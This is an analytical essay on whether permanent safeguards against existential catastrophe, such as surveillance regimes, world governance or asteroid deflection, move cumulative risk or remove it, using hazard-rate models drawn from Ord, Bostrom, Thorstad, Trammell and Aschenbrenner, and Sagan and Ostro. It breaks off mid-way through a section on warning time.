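# Can safeguards meant to last forever become a danger themselves?

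## Why would anyone want a safeguard that lasts forever, and what is the objection?

A safeguard is a rule, an institution or a technical system meant to prevent a catastrophe. Examples include the treaty against biological weapons, the locks on nuclear warheads and the telescopes that search for asteroids. People can abandon nearly all safeguards if they change their minds. A government can leave a treaty, for example, and a legislature can stop funding a telescope. The founders of a permanent safeguard intend that no one will ever be able to remove it. The usual legal means is entrenchment, which makes a rule or an institution harder to change than ordinary ones. A constitution that requires a two-thirds vote for amendments is slightly entrenched, and a clause that forbids its own amendment is about as entrenched as a text can be. A one-way ratchet is a half-permanent safeguard, a rule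 that later generations may make stricter but never less strict.

The case for permanent safeguards concerns existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have been worth. A collapse from which civilisation never recovers or a tyranny that never ends would count. Hardly anyone would want a permanent safeguard against lesser disasters such as floods or bank failures.

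### How a small risk adds up

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. Stern (2023), in *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction*, called this "quite a specific number, and an alarming one". Ord could not have calculated it from the frequency of past existential catastrophes, since there have been none, so it is best read as one informed person's judgement of roughly how large the danger is.

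One in six per century is a hazard rate: the chance that a given failure happens in one period, here a century, if it has not happened before. Cumulative risk is the chance that the failure happens at least once over many periods. To last ten centuries humanity has to get through each of them in turn. If the chance of getting through one is 5/6 and never changes, the chance of getting through all ten is 5/6 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 16%. The cumulative risk is the remaining 84%, the figure that Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, give for Ord's estimate over a thousand years. In general, a constant hazard rate *h* over *n* centuries gives a cumulative risk of

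1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ

and for any *h* above zero this creeps towards certainty as *n* grows. A smaller *h* only makes it slower. At 1% per century the odds of catastrophe pass one half after about 69 centuries.

The same formula, applied to the past, explains why Ord thinks the present is unusual. *Homo sapiens* has been around for some 2,000 centuries. If the natural risk had been 1% per century, the chance of surviving this long would have been about two in a billion, so the risk from natural causes, such as asteroids and volcanoes, must be far lower. In an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, Ord said it could not be much above one in 10,000 per century. Almost all of the risk in his one-in-six estimate therefore comes from things people have made or may soon make, such as engineered diseases and artificial intelligence.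 He added that humanity could survive only a handful of centuries at this level of risk.

Ord's proposed solution is existential security, "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". The forum post *What is existential security* collects his explanations of the idea. He distinguishes escaping immediate danger from permanently protecting humanity's potential, which calls for "lasting safeguards". A one-time reduction in risk would not be enough. If humanity cut the risk to 1% per century and held it there, it would still have only 100 centuries on average before an existential catastrophe, about a twentieth of the time it has already existed. But if the risk started at 1% and then fell by a tenth every century, the chance of never suffering such a catastrophe would be just over 90%. Ord does not ask for zero risk, and he warns that attempts to reach it "may well be counter-productive".

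A safeguard can be meant to last and still be removable, but then it protects people only as long as every generation chooses to keep it. Suppose there is a 5% chance each century that some government drops it because it has lost interest, is short of money, or faces an election. The chance that the safeguard lasts 100 centuries is then about 0.6%. Anyone who takes the long run seriously and distrusts later generations even slightly therefore has a reason to make it impossible to repeal.

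### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the best-known description of what strong protection might involve in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls (good inventions) and grey ones (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and no one can put a ball back. His example is a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Nuclear weapons turned out to need kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, but nobody knew that in 1933.

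Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. This is the present state of the world, in which governments cannot reliably detect and stop every individual or small group that breaks the law, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. Human motives also vary so widely that a few people would bring civilisation down even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He mentions a stricter version, with existential catastrophe as the threshold, but most of the paper concerns the milder one.

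Bostrom then looks for ways to make such a world stable. Halting all technological development is hardly realistic, and he thinks the resulting permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He does favour holding back a few especially dangerous lines of research. Changing people's motives would not help much. Where one determined person is enough to cause the disaster, the number of such people has to fall to zero, and Bostrom guesses that halving it would cut this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%.

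That leaves two remedies. One is preventive policing good enough to intercept anybody who begins to prepare an act of mass destruction. Bostrom's example is a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software scans the recordings, and officers step in when something looks wrong. He estimates that it would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. The other remedy is global governance strong enough to bind states, because domestic policing can't stop a government that is racing to build the weapon or refuses to police its own territory. Some vulnerabilities need only one of these remedies and some need both. Bostrom thinks the two together would stabilise most vulnerabilities.

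Bostrom does not argue that either should be impossible to remove, but two points in his paper support making them permanent. First, a dangerous discovery cannot be undone, so if no technology is ever developed to protect against it, the world remains vulnerable permanently. Second, the warning time may be only hours or days, too short to build a surveillance system from nothing, so the system would have to be ready in advance and presumably stay ready.

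Bostrom argues that the possibility of a black ball is one reason in favour of stronger policing and governance, and that people had given this reason too little weight. He stops short of recommending his two remedies. He says little about their drawbacks, on the ground that they are already well known, and offers "no judgment about the overall balance". How much the reason weighs depends on how likely the hypothesis is. Bostrom leaves open whether it is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen proposes a rough opposite, the Friendly World Hypothesis, on which such ruinous capabilities are extremely unlikely to turn up even if the world stays as loosely governed as it is. He thinks disagreement over which hypothesis is true underlies many disputes about existential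 risk.

### A world system of governance

Bostrom asks what could stabilise a dangerous world. Jebari and Adler ask whether anything of the kind is likely to come about, and whether it would lower the risk permanently. They start from the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that extinction risk is unusually high now, will stay high for a few centuries, and will then drop permanently to a very low level. Many writers assume something like it, but the philosopher David Thorstad had complained that hardly anyone defends the permanent drop. Jebari and Adler set out to defend it.

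A world system of governance, as they use the term, is a set of global political institutions that makes war between states much less likely, settles disputes with an authority the parties accept as legitimate, and makes cooperation far easier. It might be a world state with a monopoly on force, or a union of sovereign states so closely tied together that war between them is practically impossible. They leave the form open and argue that any version would lower extinction risk, because great powers would no longer fight one another with weapons of mass destruction or cut corners on safety in arms races, and could act together on pandemics and the climate. The effect comes from changing the structure of international politics, so it would not depend on world leaders caring more about extinction than today's leaders do.

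They draw on the main schools of thought in international relations to consider whether such a system will come. Some realists, who explain states' behaviour by the need for security, think nuclear weapons make full independence too dangerous to last. Liberals expect trade, shared institutions and the spread of democracy to bind states together. Alexander Wendt belongs to the constructivist school, which stresses ideas such as honour and recognition. He holds that a world state is inevitable and guesses that it will take about 200 years.

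The argument is weakest on durability. Jebari and Adler grant that if a world system of governance fell apart after a few centuries, the time of perils hypothesis might not hold. They reply mostly by reporting that several of the theorists believe their own preferred version would be stable. Those beliefs rest on arguments, as there is no world government to observe. Jebari and Adler conclude only that the argument makes it more likely that humanity can survive the coming centuries and perhaps millennia. They do not claim to have shown that humanity will last a billion years.

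### The objection

People have doubted permanent safeguards for some time. In 1994 the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro worried that a system for deflecting asteroids might add to the danger, and Bostrom himself warns that global governance could create a "single point of failure". *Beware Competent World Govt*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog, lists ways a world government might go wrong. It might rot, lead civilisation to suicide, or competently serve bad values, a worry Hanson had earlier missed. Another post, *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, criticises Bostrom directly and concludes that his surveillance state "would plausibly cause a net increase in existential risk".

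These worries concern different kinds of failure, and the differences matter.

Capture happens when a person or group gains control of a safeguard and uses it for their own ends. Bostrom records in a note that during the August 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev, the plotters at one point held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases. If they had kept the briefcases, a system for controlling the arsenal would have become a tool of their rule.

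Corruption is slower and doesn't require anyone to seize the safeguard. The meaning of its rules or the behavior of its keepers changes gradually. For example, a surveillance office with a mandate to stop "preparations for mass destruction" might apply that mandate to bomb-making in its first decade, to the publication of certain chemistry papers in its fifth, and to workers' strikes at power stations in its twelfth.

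A brittle failure comes suddenly and does great harm because so much depended on the safeguard. Suppose a single world authority decides which biological research may go ahead, and it mistakenly forbids work that would have led to a vaccine. When the disease arrives, no laboratory anywhere has the vaccine.

A lapse only ends the protection, leaving people as exposed as they were without it. Jebari and Adler's world system of governance would lapse if it collapsed and its members went back to arming against each other.

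The objection can now go into four steps:

1. Every safeguard has a hazard rate of its own. In any century there is some chance, perhaps a very small one, that it fails.
2. Permanence gives that rate unlimited time to act.
3. Some of the possible failures are as final as the threat the safeguard was meant to prevent.
4. So a permanent safeguard moves the cumulative risk from the threat to itself, and does not remove it.

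The first premise has plenty of everyday support. Wiblin and colleagues recount that in 2007 the foot-and-mouth virus escaped through a badly maintained pipe from a laboratory under the top level of biosecurity, then escaped again two weeks after the authorities renewed the laboratory's licence. They also note that a treaty against biological weapons inspired Japan's programme to develop them in the Second World War, on the reasoning that anything the Western powers wanted to outlaw must work well. These episodes support the claim that safeguards fail, sometimes perversely. But neither came close to an existential catastrophe, so they don't show how often a safeguard would fail on the scale that the third premise requires.

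That premise relies on the idea of an absorbing state, a condition that cannot be left once entered. Extinction is the clearest example. *The lethal reality hypothesis*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, grants that a highly competent singleton (a single authority over the whole world) is "somewhat" an absorbing state too. A tyranny with perfect surveillance and no foreign rivals might also be one. Lock-in is a related but looser notion. It is an event after which some feature of the long-term future is very unlikely to change. A permanent safeguard that works as its founders hoped is already a lock-in. If someone captures it, the features that stopped people from removing it will protect the captor.

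The conclusion depends on the third premise. If safeguards could only lapse, people could rebuild them, and the worst outcome would be a return to the original danger. The objection applies to permanent safeguards, not to safeguards in general. A quarantine law that expires after fifty years also has a hazard rate, but it has only those fifty years in which to go wrong. The conclusion is also only that the danger has moved, not that it has increased. One would have to compare the safeguard's hazard rate with the threat's to show that a permanent safeguard leaves humanity worse off, as *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* claims of Bostrom's surveillance state.

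## Does a permanent safeguard remove cumulative risk or only move it?

In theory, whether a permanent safeguard removes cumulative risk or only moves it depends on three hazard rates. Let *u* be the chance per century that the threat destroys a civilisation with no safeguard. Few safeguards stop a threat completely, so let *r* be the chance per century that it destroys a civilisation that has one. Let *c* be the chance per century that the safeguard itself causes the catastrophe, whether through capture, corruption or a brittle failure. Assume at first that all three rates stay constant forever and that every failure is final.

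An unprotected civilisation gets through a century with probability 1 − *u*. A protected one has to escape both the remaining threat and the safeguard, and the chance of that is (1 − *r*)(1 − *c*). When the rates are small this is almost exactly 1 − (*r* + *c*), so the two dangers simply add up. The chance of surviving *n* centuries is then about

(1 − *r* − *c*)ⁿ

and the expected lifetime is 1/(*r* + *c*) centuries.

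If a threat carries a 1% risk per century and a safeguard stops nine-tenths of it, the remaining risk *r* is 0.1%. If the safeguard also adds a 0.3% risk of its own, the total falls from 1% to 0.4%. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has measured such rates.

| | Total hazard rate | Survives 10 centuries | Survives 100 centuries | Survives 1,000 centuries | Expected lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
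| No safeguard | 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 100 centuries |
| Safeguard with a 0.3% risk of its own | 0.4% | 96% | 67% | 1.8% | 250 centuries |
| Same safeguard with no risk of its own | 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 1,000 centuries |

On these numbers the safeguard is well worth having. It adds 150 centuries to civilisation's expected lifetime, more time than has passed since people began to farm. But it falls far short of permanent protection. The chance of lasting a thousand centuries, only about half as long as *Homo sapiens* has already existed, is still under 2%. As the bottom row shows, the expected lifetime would be four times as long if the safeguard carried no risk of its own.

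Over 100 centuries the cumulative risk without the safeguard is 63%, all of it from the threat. With the safeguard it is 33%, of which about 8 points come from the threat and 25 from the safeguard. So the safeguard cuts the risk from the threat by 55 points but adds 25 points of its own, for a net reduction of 30.

The objection's conclusion, that the risk has only moved, is strictly true only if *c* is at least *u* − *r*, which is 0.9% in the example. If *c* were exactly 0.9%, the safeguard would replace one danger with an equal one, and above that people would be better off without it. Below 0.9%, it would move some of the risk and remove some.

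The objection is still right in one sense, whatever the numbers. With constant rates, the cumulative risk over an unlimited future is 100% in every row of the table. The safeguard postpones the catastrophe and changes its likely cause. At 0.3% for the safeguard and 0.1% for the threat, the safeguard is three times as likely as the threat to end civilisation. Postponement can satisfy someone who wants the next 10,000 years to go better, but not someone who will accept only permanent protection.

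### What it takes to survive indefinitely

Constant rates are a special case. In *Survival Strategies*, a paper on whether anything from computer files to a civilisation can last forever, Eubanks (2008) starts from the same result and finds that avoiding it requires the chance of surviving each year to rise towards certainty fast enough.

The exact condition is that the hazard rates, added up over the whole future, come to a finite total. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, put it in continuous time. If δₜ is the hazard rate at time *t*, the probability of never suffering a catastrophe is

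S∞ = e^(−X), where X = ∫ δₜ dt from now onwards

so X is the area under the curve of the hazard rate. They call X "cumulative risk", but it is a sum of rates and can be larger than one, so "total hazard" is a safer name here. The reason for the formula is that surviving a period with a small hazard *h* has a probability close to e^(−h). Multiplying these probabilities together adds up the hazards in the exponent. If the sum grows without limit, the chance of survival shrinks to nothing, and if it settles at some finite X, the chance settles at e^(−X).

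Ord's example of a risk that starts at 1% and falls by a tenth every century meets the condition. The rates add up to 10%, and e^(−0.1) gives his figure of just over 90%. Eubanks describes such cases in terms of "years at risk". Here the infinite future is about as dangerous as ten centuries at the starting rate.

The risk has to fall quickly enough, not just keep falling. Suppose it starts at Ord's one in six. If it falls in proportion to 1/*t*, it is a sixth in the first century, a twelfth in the second and an eighteenth in the third. If it falls in proportion to 1/*t*², it is a sixth, a twenty-fourth and a fifty-fourth. Both sequences approach zero, but the chances of long-term survival are very different.

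| Centuries survived | Rate stays at 1/6 | Rate falls as 1/*t* | Rate falls as 1/*t*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16% | 60% | 76% |
| 100 | practically 0 | 41% | 75% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 28% | 75% |
| 1,000,000 | practically 0 | 9% | 75% |

The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, though very slowly, so the chance of survival in the third column keeps falling towards zero. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.64, and nearly all of the danger in the last column is over within ten centuries.

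This difference matters little when the risk is already small. If the risk starts at 1% per century and falls as 1/*t*, the chance of surviving a million centuries is 87%, even though the chance of surviving forever is zero. The finite-total condition determines only whether surviving forever is possible.

For a safeguard, the condition applies to *r* and *c* together. Suppose the safeguard improves so that the remaining risk from the threat, *r*, falls as 1/*t*², while the safeguard's own risk, *c*, stays at 0.3% per century. The total over all centuries is still infinite, as it would be with any constant risk, however small. The 0.3% alone lowers the chance of surviving 1,000 centuries to about 5%.

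Extra copies don't protect against an event that destroys all of them, as Eubanks shows with hard drives. Someone stores data on one drive, adds another every year and replaces any that fail with copies of the surviving ones. Even if each drive has a 50% chance of failing in any year, the data have about a 29% chance of lasting forever, because all the drives are less likely to fail at once as their number grows. But this assumes that the drives fail independently. If there is any fixed yearly chance of an event that destroys them all, such as a giant comet strike, the chance of lasting forever falls to zero. Similarly, a dozen offices guarding the same safeguard offer less protection if one event could disable or corrupt all twelve.

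A single world authority has no independent copies. Eubanks argues that a subject that can't copy itself can survive only by getting endlessly better at predicting its surroundings. Entrenchment makes this harder, because rules that no one may change can't improve, although the people who apply them might. A safeguard that could rewrite itself would avoid this problem, but Eubanks thinks self-modification brings others, which he connects with Alan Turing's proof that no general method can tell whether a program will ever stop. Some writers claim that AI could keep an institution's drift close to zero, but even at a low constant rate of drift, the risk would still accumulate.

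In practice, natural catastrophes limit how long humanity can survive. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an upper limit of one in 870,000 per year for the natural risk, which is close to Ord's figure of 0.01% per century. They leave this risk out of their calculations, so "survival" in their formula means lasting until a natural catastrophe. A safeguard with a risk of 0.3% per century would be at least 26 times as dangerous as nature. One with a risk of 0.001% per century would also violate the finite-total condition, but it would hardly shorten humanity's expected future.

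### Will the danger fall?

The condition depends heavily on the permanent drop in risk that the time of perils hypothesis predicts. *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad, 2023) gives reasons to doubt that drop. Defenders of the hypothesis blame today's high risk on powerful new technologies. Future technologies will probably be far more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will rise.

*High risk, low reward* also contains a simple model that assumes a constant risk per century and values every century of human existence equally. In this model, if the risk is 20% per century, cutting it by 90% in every future century is worth only 45 extra centuries. The same formula applied to the example above, where the safeguard cuts a 1% risk by 60%, gives 150 extra centuries, the difference between 250 and 100. Protecting only the next few centuries is worth less, because removing all risk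 for *N* centuries adds only *N* centuries of value. Thorstad finds it hard to believe that institutions founded today will still stand, or have successors, millions of years from now.

He agrees that a time of perils would change these sums, provided it is short and the risk afterwards is very low. He assumes a risk of 20% per century during the dangerous period and 0.1% per century after it. If the period lasts two centuries, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 16 centuries. If it lasts fifty, the same cut is worth a tenth of a century, because humanity would almost certainly die out before reaching safety. He compares the two cases to facing a 20% chance of death each day for a weekend and each day for a year. It makes sense to spend heavily on surviving the weekend, but nobody is likely to survive the year.

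Thorstad then examines the reasons given for expecting a lasting drop in risk. Carl Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad replies that they say little about how or how fast. One of the virtues Ord mentions is unity. Some countries already hold at least a twentieth of the world's people, so if one of their governments came to care about everyone, it would have at most twenty times as many people to care about. Thorstad thinks this change would be useful but much too small. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids, but asteroids are a tiny part of the risk on Ord's own figures, and people could carry an engineered disease from one planet to another. Thorstad sets aside the suggestion that AI might end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under one controlling authority, because it raises too many questions for one paper. That is a large omission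 here, since such an authority would in effect be a permanent safeguard.

He takes the economic argument more seriously. Leopold Aschenbrenner published an early version in 2020, and the paper he later wrote with Philip Trammell develops it. In their model the hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ Aᵅ xᵝ

where δ̄ is a constant that sets the scale. *A* is the level of technology, which fixes how much people could consume, and *x* is the share of this that they do consume. The rest goes on safety, or they forgo it because they have banned some risky way of producing things. The exponent α says how steeply better technology raises the danger, and β how steeply restraint lowers it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is larger than α. Then a society can lower its risk by keeping consumption where it is and putting all further growth into safety.

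A planner chooses *x* over time. While people are poor, more consumption does them a lot of good and the future they might lose is worth comparatively little, so the planner sets *x* at 1 and the hazard rate rises with technology. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less and they have more to lose, so the planner gives up a growing share of what they could consume and the hazard rate starts to fall. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, a name they also use for pollution that first grows with income and then declines.

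Whether the hazard rate falls fast enough depends on γ, which measures how quickly the benefit of further consumption wears off. If γ is below 1, the rate levels off above zero and catastrophe is eventually certain. If γ is exactly 1, the rate falls as 1/*t*, which is still too slow. If γ is above 1, the rate eventually falls exponentially, so the total hazard is finite. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set γ to 1.5, a central estimate in the economic literature, and today's risk to about 0.1% per year, a figure the economist Nicholas Stern used in 2007. They get a 65% chance of long-term survival.

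One of Thorstad's complaints about the 2020 version was that consumption drove the danger and technology did not. The newer model addresses this by having better technology raise the danger directly, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner think their argument withstands his criticism. Another complaint is that real societies don't do what is best, because every country would like others to pay for the world's safety. The newer model allows for a very impatient planner but still has only one, so it leaves most of this objection unanswered.

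The most relevant objection here is that safety measures can themselves be dangerous. The formula leaves this out because it assumes that holding back always lowers the risk. If the safety measures carry a constant risk of 0.3% per century, the 65% chance of survival falls to about 3% over 1,000 centuries. Thorstad's doubt and the objection to permanent safeguards share the point that even a society rich and careful enough to bring *r* close to zero also has to bring *c* down.

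Trammell and Aschenbrenner also warn about using a permanent safeguard to stop technology where it is. If existing technology creates the danger, a freeze holds the hazard rate constant, and survival becomes impossible in the long run. They illustrate this with a world that keeps returning to 1924. The risk in that year may have been lower than it is now, but people would have to live through the last century's nuclear standoffs again and again. The revised *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that the growth rate with the least risk is typically above zero. If the danger instead comes from the act of discovery, as in Bostrom's picture of drawing balls from an urn, then stopping discovery prevents new risk. A freeze could work in that case, though whoever enforces it would still pose a danger.

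If the threat falls, as optimists expect, a permanent safeguard can be worse than none. Suppose the threat stays at 1% per century for 20 centuries and then drops to 0.1%, perhaps because someone has found a cure for every engineered disease. The safeguard still stops nine-tenths of the threat and still has its own risk of 0.3% per century. Over 100 centuries, a civilisation that never builds it has a 75% chance of survival. One that builds it and can't remove it has a 72% chance, and one that takes it down after 20 centuries has an 85% chance. The safeguard is much better than nothing for the first 20 centuries, but after that it adds more risk than it removes.

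With constant rates, being unable to remove a safeguard does no harm, since a safeguard worth having this century is worth having in every later one. Permanence becomes harmful when *u* falls or *c* rises so far that the safeguard is no longer worth having. Jebari and Adler's main point about world governance doesn't depend on permanence in this strict sense. They argue that world governance would lower the risk enough to give civilisation "ample opportunity to pursue other risk-reduction strategies", and a safeguard could do that even if it lasted only a few centuries.

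The threat might also grow. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) models a world where a certain number of people or groups could each end civilisation, and each has the same small chance per year of doing so. In this model, if a fixed number of them would give civilisation an even chance of lasting 600 years, increasing that number by 1% a year would shorten the 600 years to about 190. A growing threat strengthens the case for a safeguard, because *u* − *r* gets larger and the safeguard can be more dangerous before it does net harm. But the same growth could also raise *c*, if more and more people become able to seize the safeguard.

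### When nobody knows the rate

All of these calculations assume that people know how dangerous the safeguard is, but its founders won't. Suppose they think they are equally likely to have built a good one, with a 0.01% risk of disaster per century, or a bad one, with a 1% risk. The average risk is about 0.5% per century. Ignoring the remaining threat for now, a safeguard with that risk would have only a 0.6% chance of lasting 1,000 centuries without disaster.

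The good safeguard has about a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 centuries, and the bad one has almost none. Since each is equally likely, the overall chance is about 45%. Averaging their failure rates first makes that chance look about seventy times smaller than it is.

The expected rate falls because bad safeguards fail early, so a civilisation that has gone a long time without disaster probably has a good one. After 100 centuries, the chance that the safeguard is bad has dropped from 50% to 27%, and the expected rate for the next century has dropped to about 0.28%. After 500 centuries, the chance is below 1% and the expected rate is about 0.02%. The safeguard itself has not improved over this time, and people have only gained evidence about which kind they have.

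Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, discovered the same effect in a very different setting. He wanted to explain why people in experiments value delayed rewards as if the risk of losing them became smaller with time. A later paper on psychiatric disorders, *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders*, sets out his reasoning. One weights each possible hazard rate by its probability and averages the survival curves. For one common spread of possibilities, with many low rates and a few high ones, the chance of surviving to time *t* is

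1/(1 + *kt*)

where *k* is the average rate. With an average of 0.4% per century, the chance of lasting 1,000 centuries is 20%, against 1.8% for a known rate of 0.4%.

The chance of surviving forever is still zero, because the expected rate in the formula just given falls only roughly as 1/*t*. It is also zero for the good and bad safeguards taken separately, since both have a rate above zero. It would be above zero only if there were some chance that the rate really is zero or falls quickly towards it. The calculation also assumes that the founders' choices fix the rate permanently. If circumstances instead made the rate good or bad at random each century, the average would be the right number to use, and the calculated chance would be back at 0.6%.

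The 45% may also sound more reassuring than it should. With a threat of 1% and a remaining risk of 0.1%, the bad safeguard is worse than having none, since its own risk of 1% is above the limit of 0.9%. People who could remove the safeguard might act on any evidence that they have the bad one. Where every failure is final, they would get little direct evidence before it was too late. They would have to learn from near misses, or from smaller failures of similar institutions.

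*Universal Doomsday* (2013) covers the case where people know nothing about the rates. For a civilisation facing *N* independent threats, it treats every possible chance of surviving each one as equally likely. The chance of surviving each threat then averages 1/2, so the chance of a long future is (1/2)^*N*, before taking any other evidence into account. If a safeguard abolished one threat but introduced a new, equally unknown danger, *N* would stay the same, so the objection is right under complete ignorance. Defending a safeguard requires some reason to believe that it is less dangerous than the threat it replaces, though not a precise number.

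### Failures that people can undo

Many safeguards fail simply by lapsing. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by Christian Tarsney describes a broader version of this problem, in which later events can cancel the difference made by an action meant to change the far future. Tarsney calls these "exogenous nullifying events".

Suppose the 0.3% failures in the first example are all lapses, and no one ever rebuilds the safeguard. It stays in place for 250 centuries on average before something ends the arrangement. In one case out of four this is the threat getting through. In the other three it is a lapse, and civilisation then has another 100 centuries to expect at the old rate of 1%. Its expected lifetime is therefore

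250 + (0.75 × 100) = 325 centuries

compared with 250 when every failure is final. The chance of surviving 100 centuries rises from 67% to 82%. Over 1,000 centuries it rises only from 1.8% to 2.7%, because by then the safeguard has almost certainly gone and people have been facing the full threat for a long time.

The expected lifetime is much longer if people can rebuild the safeguard after it lapses. If they have a 20% chance of doing so in each century, rebuilding takes about five centuries on average, and the expected lifetime is about 890 centuries, compared with 1,000 if the safeguard never failed. So a safeguard that fails fairly often can still provide nearly all of its benefit, as long as its failures leave people alive, free and able to start again.

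Even a lapse can leave people worse off than they would have been without the safeguard, if they have let their other defences decay in the meantime. Real safeguards can probably both lapse and fail for good. If a third of the 0.3% were final failures and the rest were lapses that no one repaired, the expected lifetime would be 300 centuries. With the same 20% chance of rebuilding in each century after a lapse, it would be about 480. Cutting final failures from 0.1% to zero would add more than 400 centuries to that, while cutting lapses to zero would add about 20.

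## Could a defence against asteroids be more dangerous than asteroids?

The calculations so far used invented hazard rates, because nobody can measure the real rates for most threats. Asteroids are a partial exception, since astronomers can use craters and telescope counts to estimate how often a large one strikes the Earth. The safeguard would be a system that pushes a threatening asteroid off course, and its main danger is that somebody could use it to push a harmless asteroid into the Earth.

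The worry goes back at least to a 1964 book by Dandridge Cole and Donald Cox, according to *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*, an essay by Founders Pledge, which advises donors. Carl Sagan made it famous in the 1990s as the "deflection dilemma". In *Carl Sagan & Edward Teller*, the NASA scientist David Morrison recalls that Sagan illustrated it with the story of Camarina, a Greek city in Sicily whose people drained a marsh to improve public health. Enemies whom the marsh had kept out then destroyed the city. Teller, a physicist and prominent advocate of nuclear weapons, wanted to develop and test asteroid defences, including nuclear ones.

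### Sagan and Ostro's comparison

Sagan and Ostro (1994) state the dilemma most fully in *Long-Range Consequences Of Interplanetary Collisions*. They estimate that the smallest asteroid that would cause a global catastrophe is about 1.5 kilometres across. Its impact would release the energy of 100,000 megatons of TNT, end agriculture and probably kill more than a billion people. This would disrupt civilisation but not necessarily end it. Such impacts happen every few hundred thousand years on average, so the chance of an impact in the next century is one in a few thousand.

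Sagan and Ostro had a nuclear defence in mind. A single large explosion might shatter the asteroid, so the operators would set off several smaller ones near its surface and measure its orbit after each. Sagan and Ostro argued that the same technique could turn a near miss into a hit. They granted that this would be harder than deflecting an asteroid away from Earth, but not ten or a hundred times harder. A new Hitler or Stalin might attempt it, or a religious fanatic hoping to hasten the end of the world, and careless technicians might cause a disaster by accident. They wrote that anyone prudent enough to guard against an impact should also guard against misuse, which had "unknown but probably much higher annual probabilities". They based "much higher" on a judgement about human beings, drawn from the history of the twentieth century, rather than on a calculation.

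A complete catalogue of asteroids makes misuse easier, because an attacker needs a large asteroid that will soon pass close enough to redirect. In 1994 astronomers knew of about 100 near-Earth asteroids a kilometre or more across, and Sagan and Ostro estimated that only about one of these a century would come close enough. They thought there were about 2,000 in total, so a complete public list would provide an opportunity about every five years. The real number turned out to be lower. Ord's *The Precipice* gives about 920 between one and ten kilometres across, which by the same reasoning means an opportunity roughly every eleven years.

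Sagan and Ostro nevertheless supported the survey. It was cheap, at an estimated $300 million, and without it nobody would know whether an impact was coming. They wanted governments to put off building the means to deflect asteroids until astronomers found one that was going to hit Earth. Since the survey would probably give decades of warning, they thought people would lose almost nothing by waiting, and later technology might be cheaper and safer. They also expected maps covered in asteroid orbits to frighten the public into demanding a defence against threats that didn't exist.

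### How safe would the system have to be?

A deflection system lowers the total risk only if misuse is less likely than the impacts it prevents, assuming the two would do similar harm. Suppose the natural risk is 1 in 5,000 per century and the system would stop every impact. The chance of catastrophic misuse would then have to stay below 1 in 5,000 per century, or once in 500,000 years. If ten governments each had such a system, each would have to keep its own chance below 1 in 50,000 per century. Governments have had nuclear weapons for about eighty years, and even eighty years without catastrophic misuse would be far too short to show that the rate is that low.

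But the limit applies only to misuse that succeeds. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that someone attempts misuse in a given century, and that the chances of them getting control of the system, hitting the Earth and not being stopped are also one in ten each. The combined chance is 1 in 10,000, which is within the limit. If each chance is one in five, the combined chance is 1 in 625, which is far above it. Nobody knows any of these numbers, so Sagan and Ostro's "probably" is hard to confirm or refute.

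The survey has since lowered the estimated risk from asteroids themselves. Ord puts the chance that an asteroid one to ten kilometres across will hit Earth at 1 in 6,000 in an average century but only 1 in 120,000 in the next century, because astronomers have found about 95% of asteroids that size and know of none on a collision course.

| What the system would prevent | Natural chance per century | Catastrophic misuse must be rarer than |
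|---|---|---|
| Any civilisation-disrupting impact (Sagan and Ostro) | 1 in 5,000 | once in 500,000 years |
| Asteroids of 1–10 km in an average century (Ord) | 1 in 6,000 | once in 600,000 years |
| Asteroids of 1–10 km in the next century (Ord) | 1 in 120,000 | once in 12 million years |

So a successful survey weakens the case for a standing defence, at least for now. The philosopher Joel Marks (2022), in *The Worst Case*, objects that finding asteroids changes what people know but does nothing to the one that is actually going to hit. That is true, but a decision has to rest on what people know. If astronomers have checked 95% of the candidates and ruled out an impact from all of those, there is much less left to defend against.

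Ord accepts the dilemma. He thinks a self-inflicted impact is extremely unlikely, though perhaps still a bigger risk than a natural one. He considers asteroids and comets the best handled of all existential risks. That success came from telescopes, since nobody had yet moved an asteroid when he wrote.

### How much warning is enough?

Waiting is safe if the warning is longer than the time people need to agree on a plan, build the spacecraft, reach the asteroid and let the push take effect. The last of these can take years. The aim is usually to speed the asteroid up or slow it down very slightly, so that it crosses the Earth's path a few minutes early or late. Byers and Boley (2023), in *Planetary Defence*, give a rough rule for the change in speed that moves its closest approach by one Earth radius:

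Δv = 3.5 cm/s ÷ *T*

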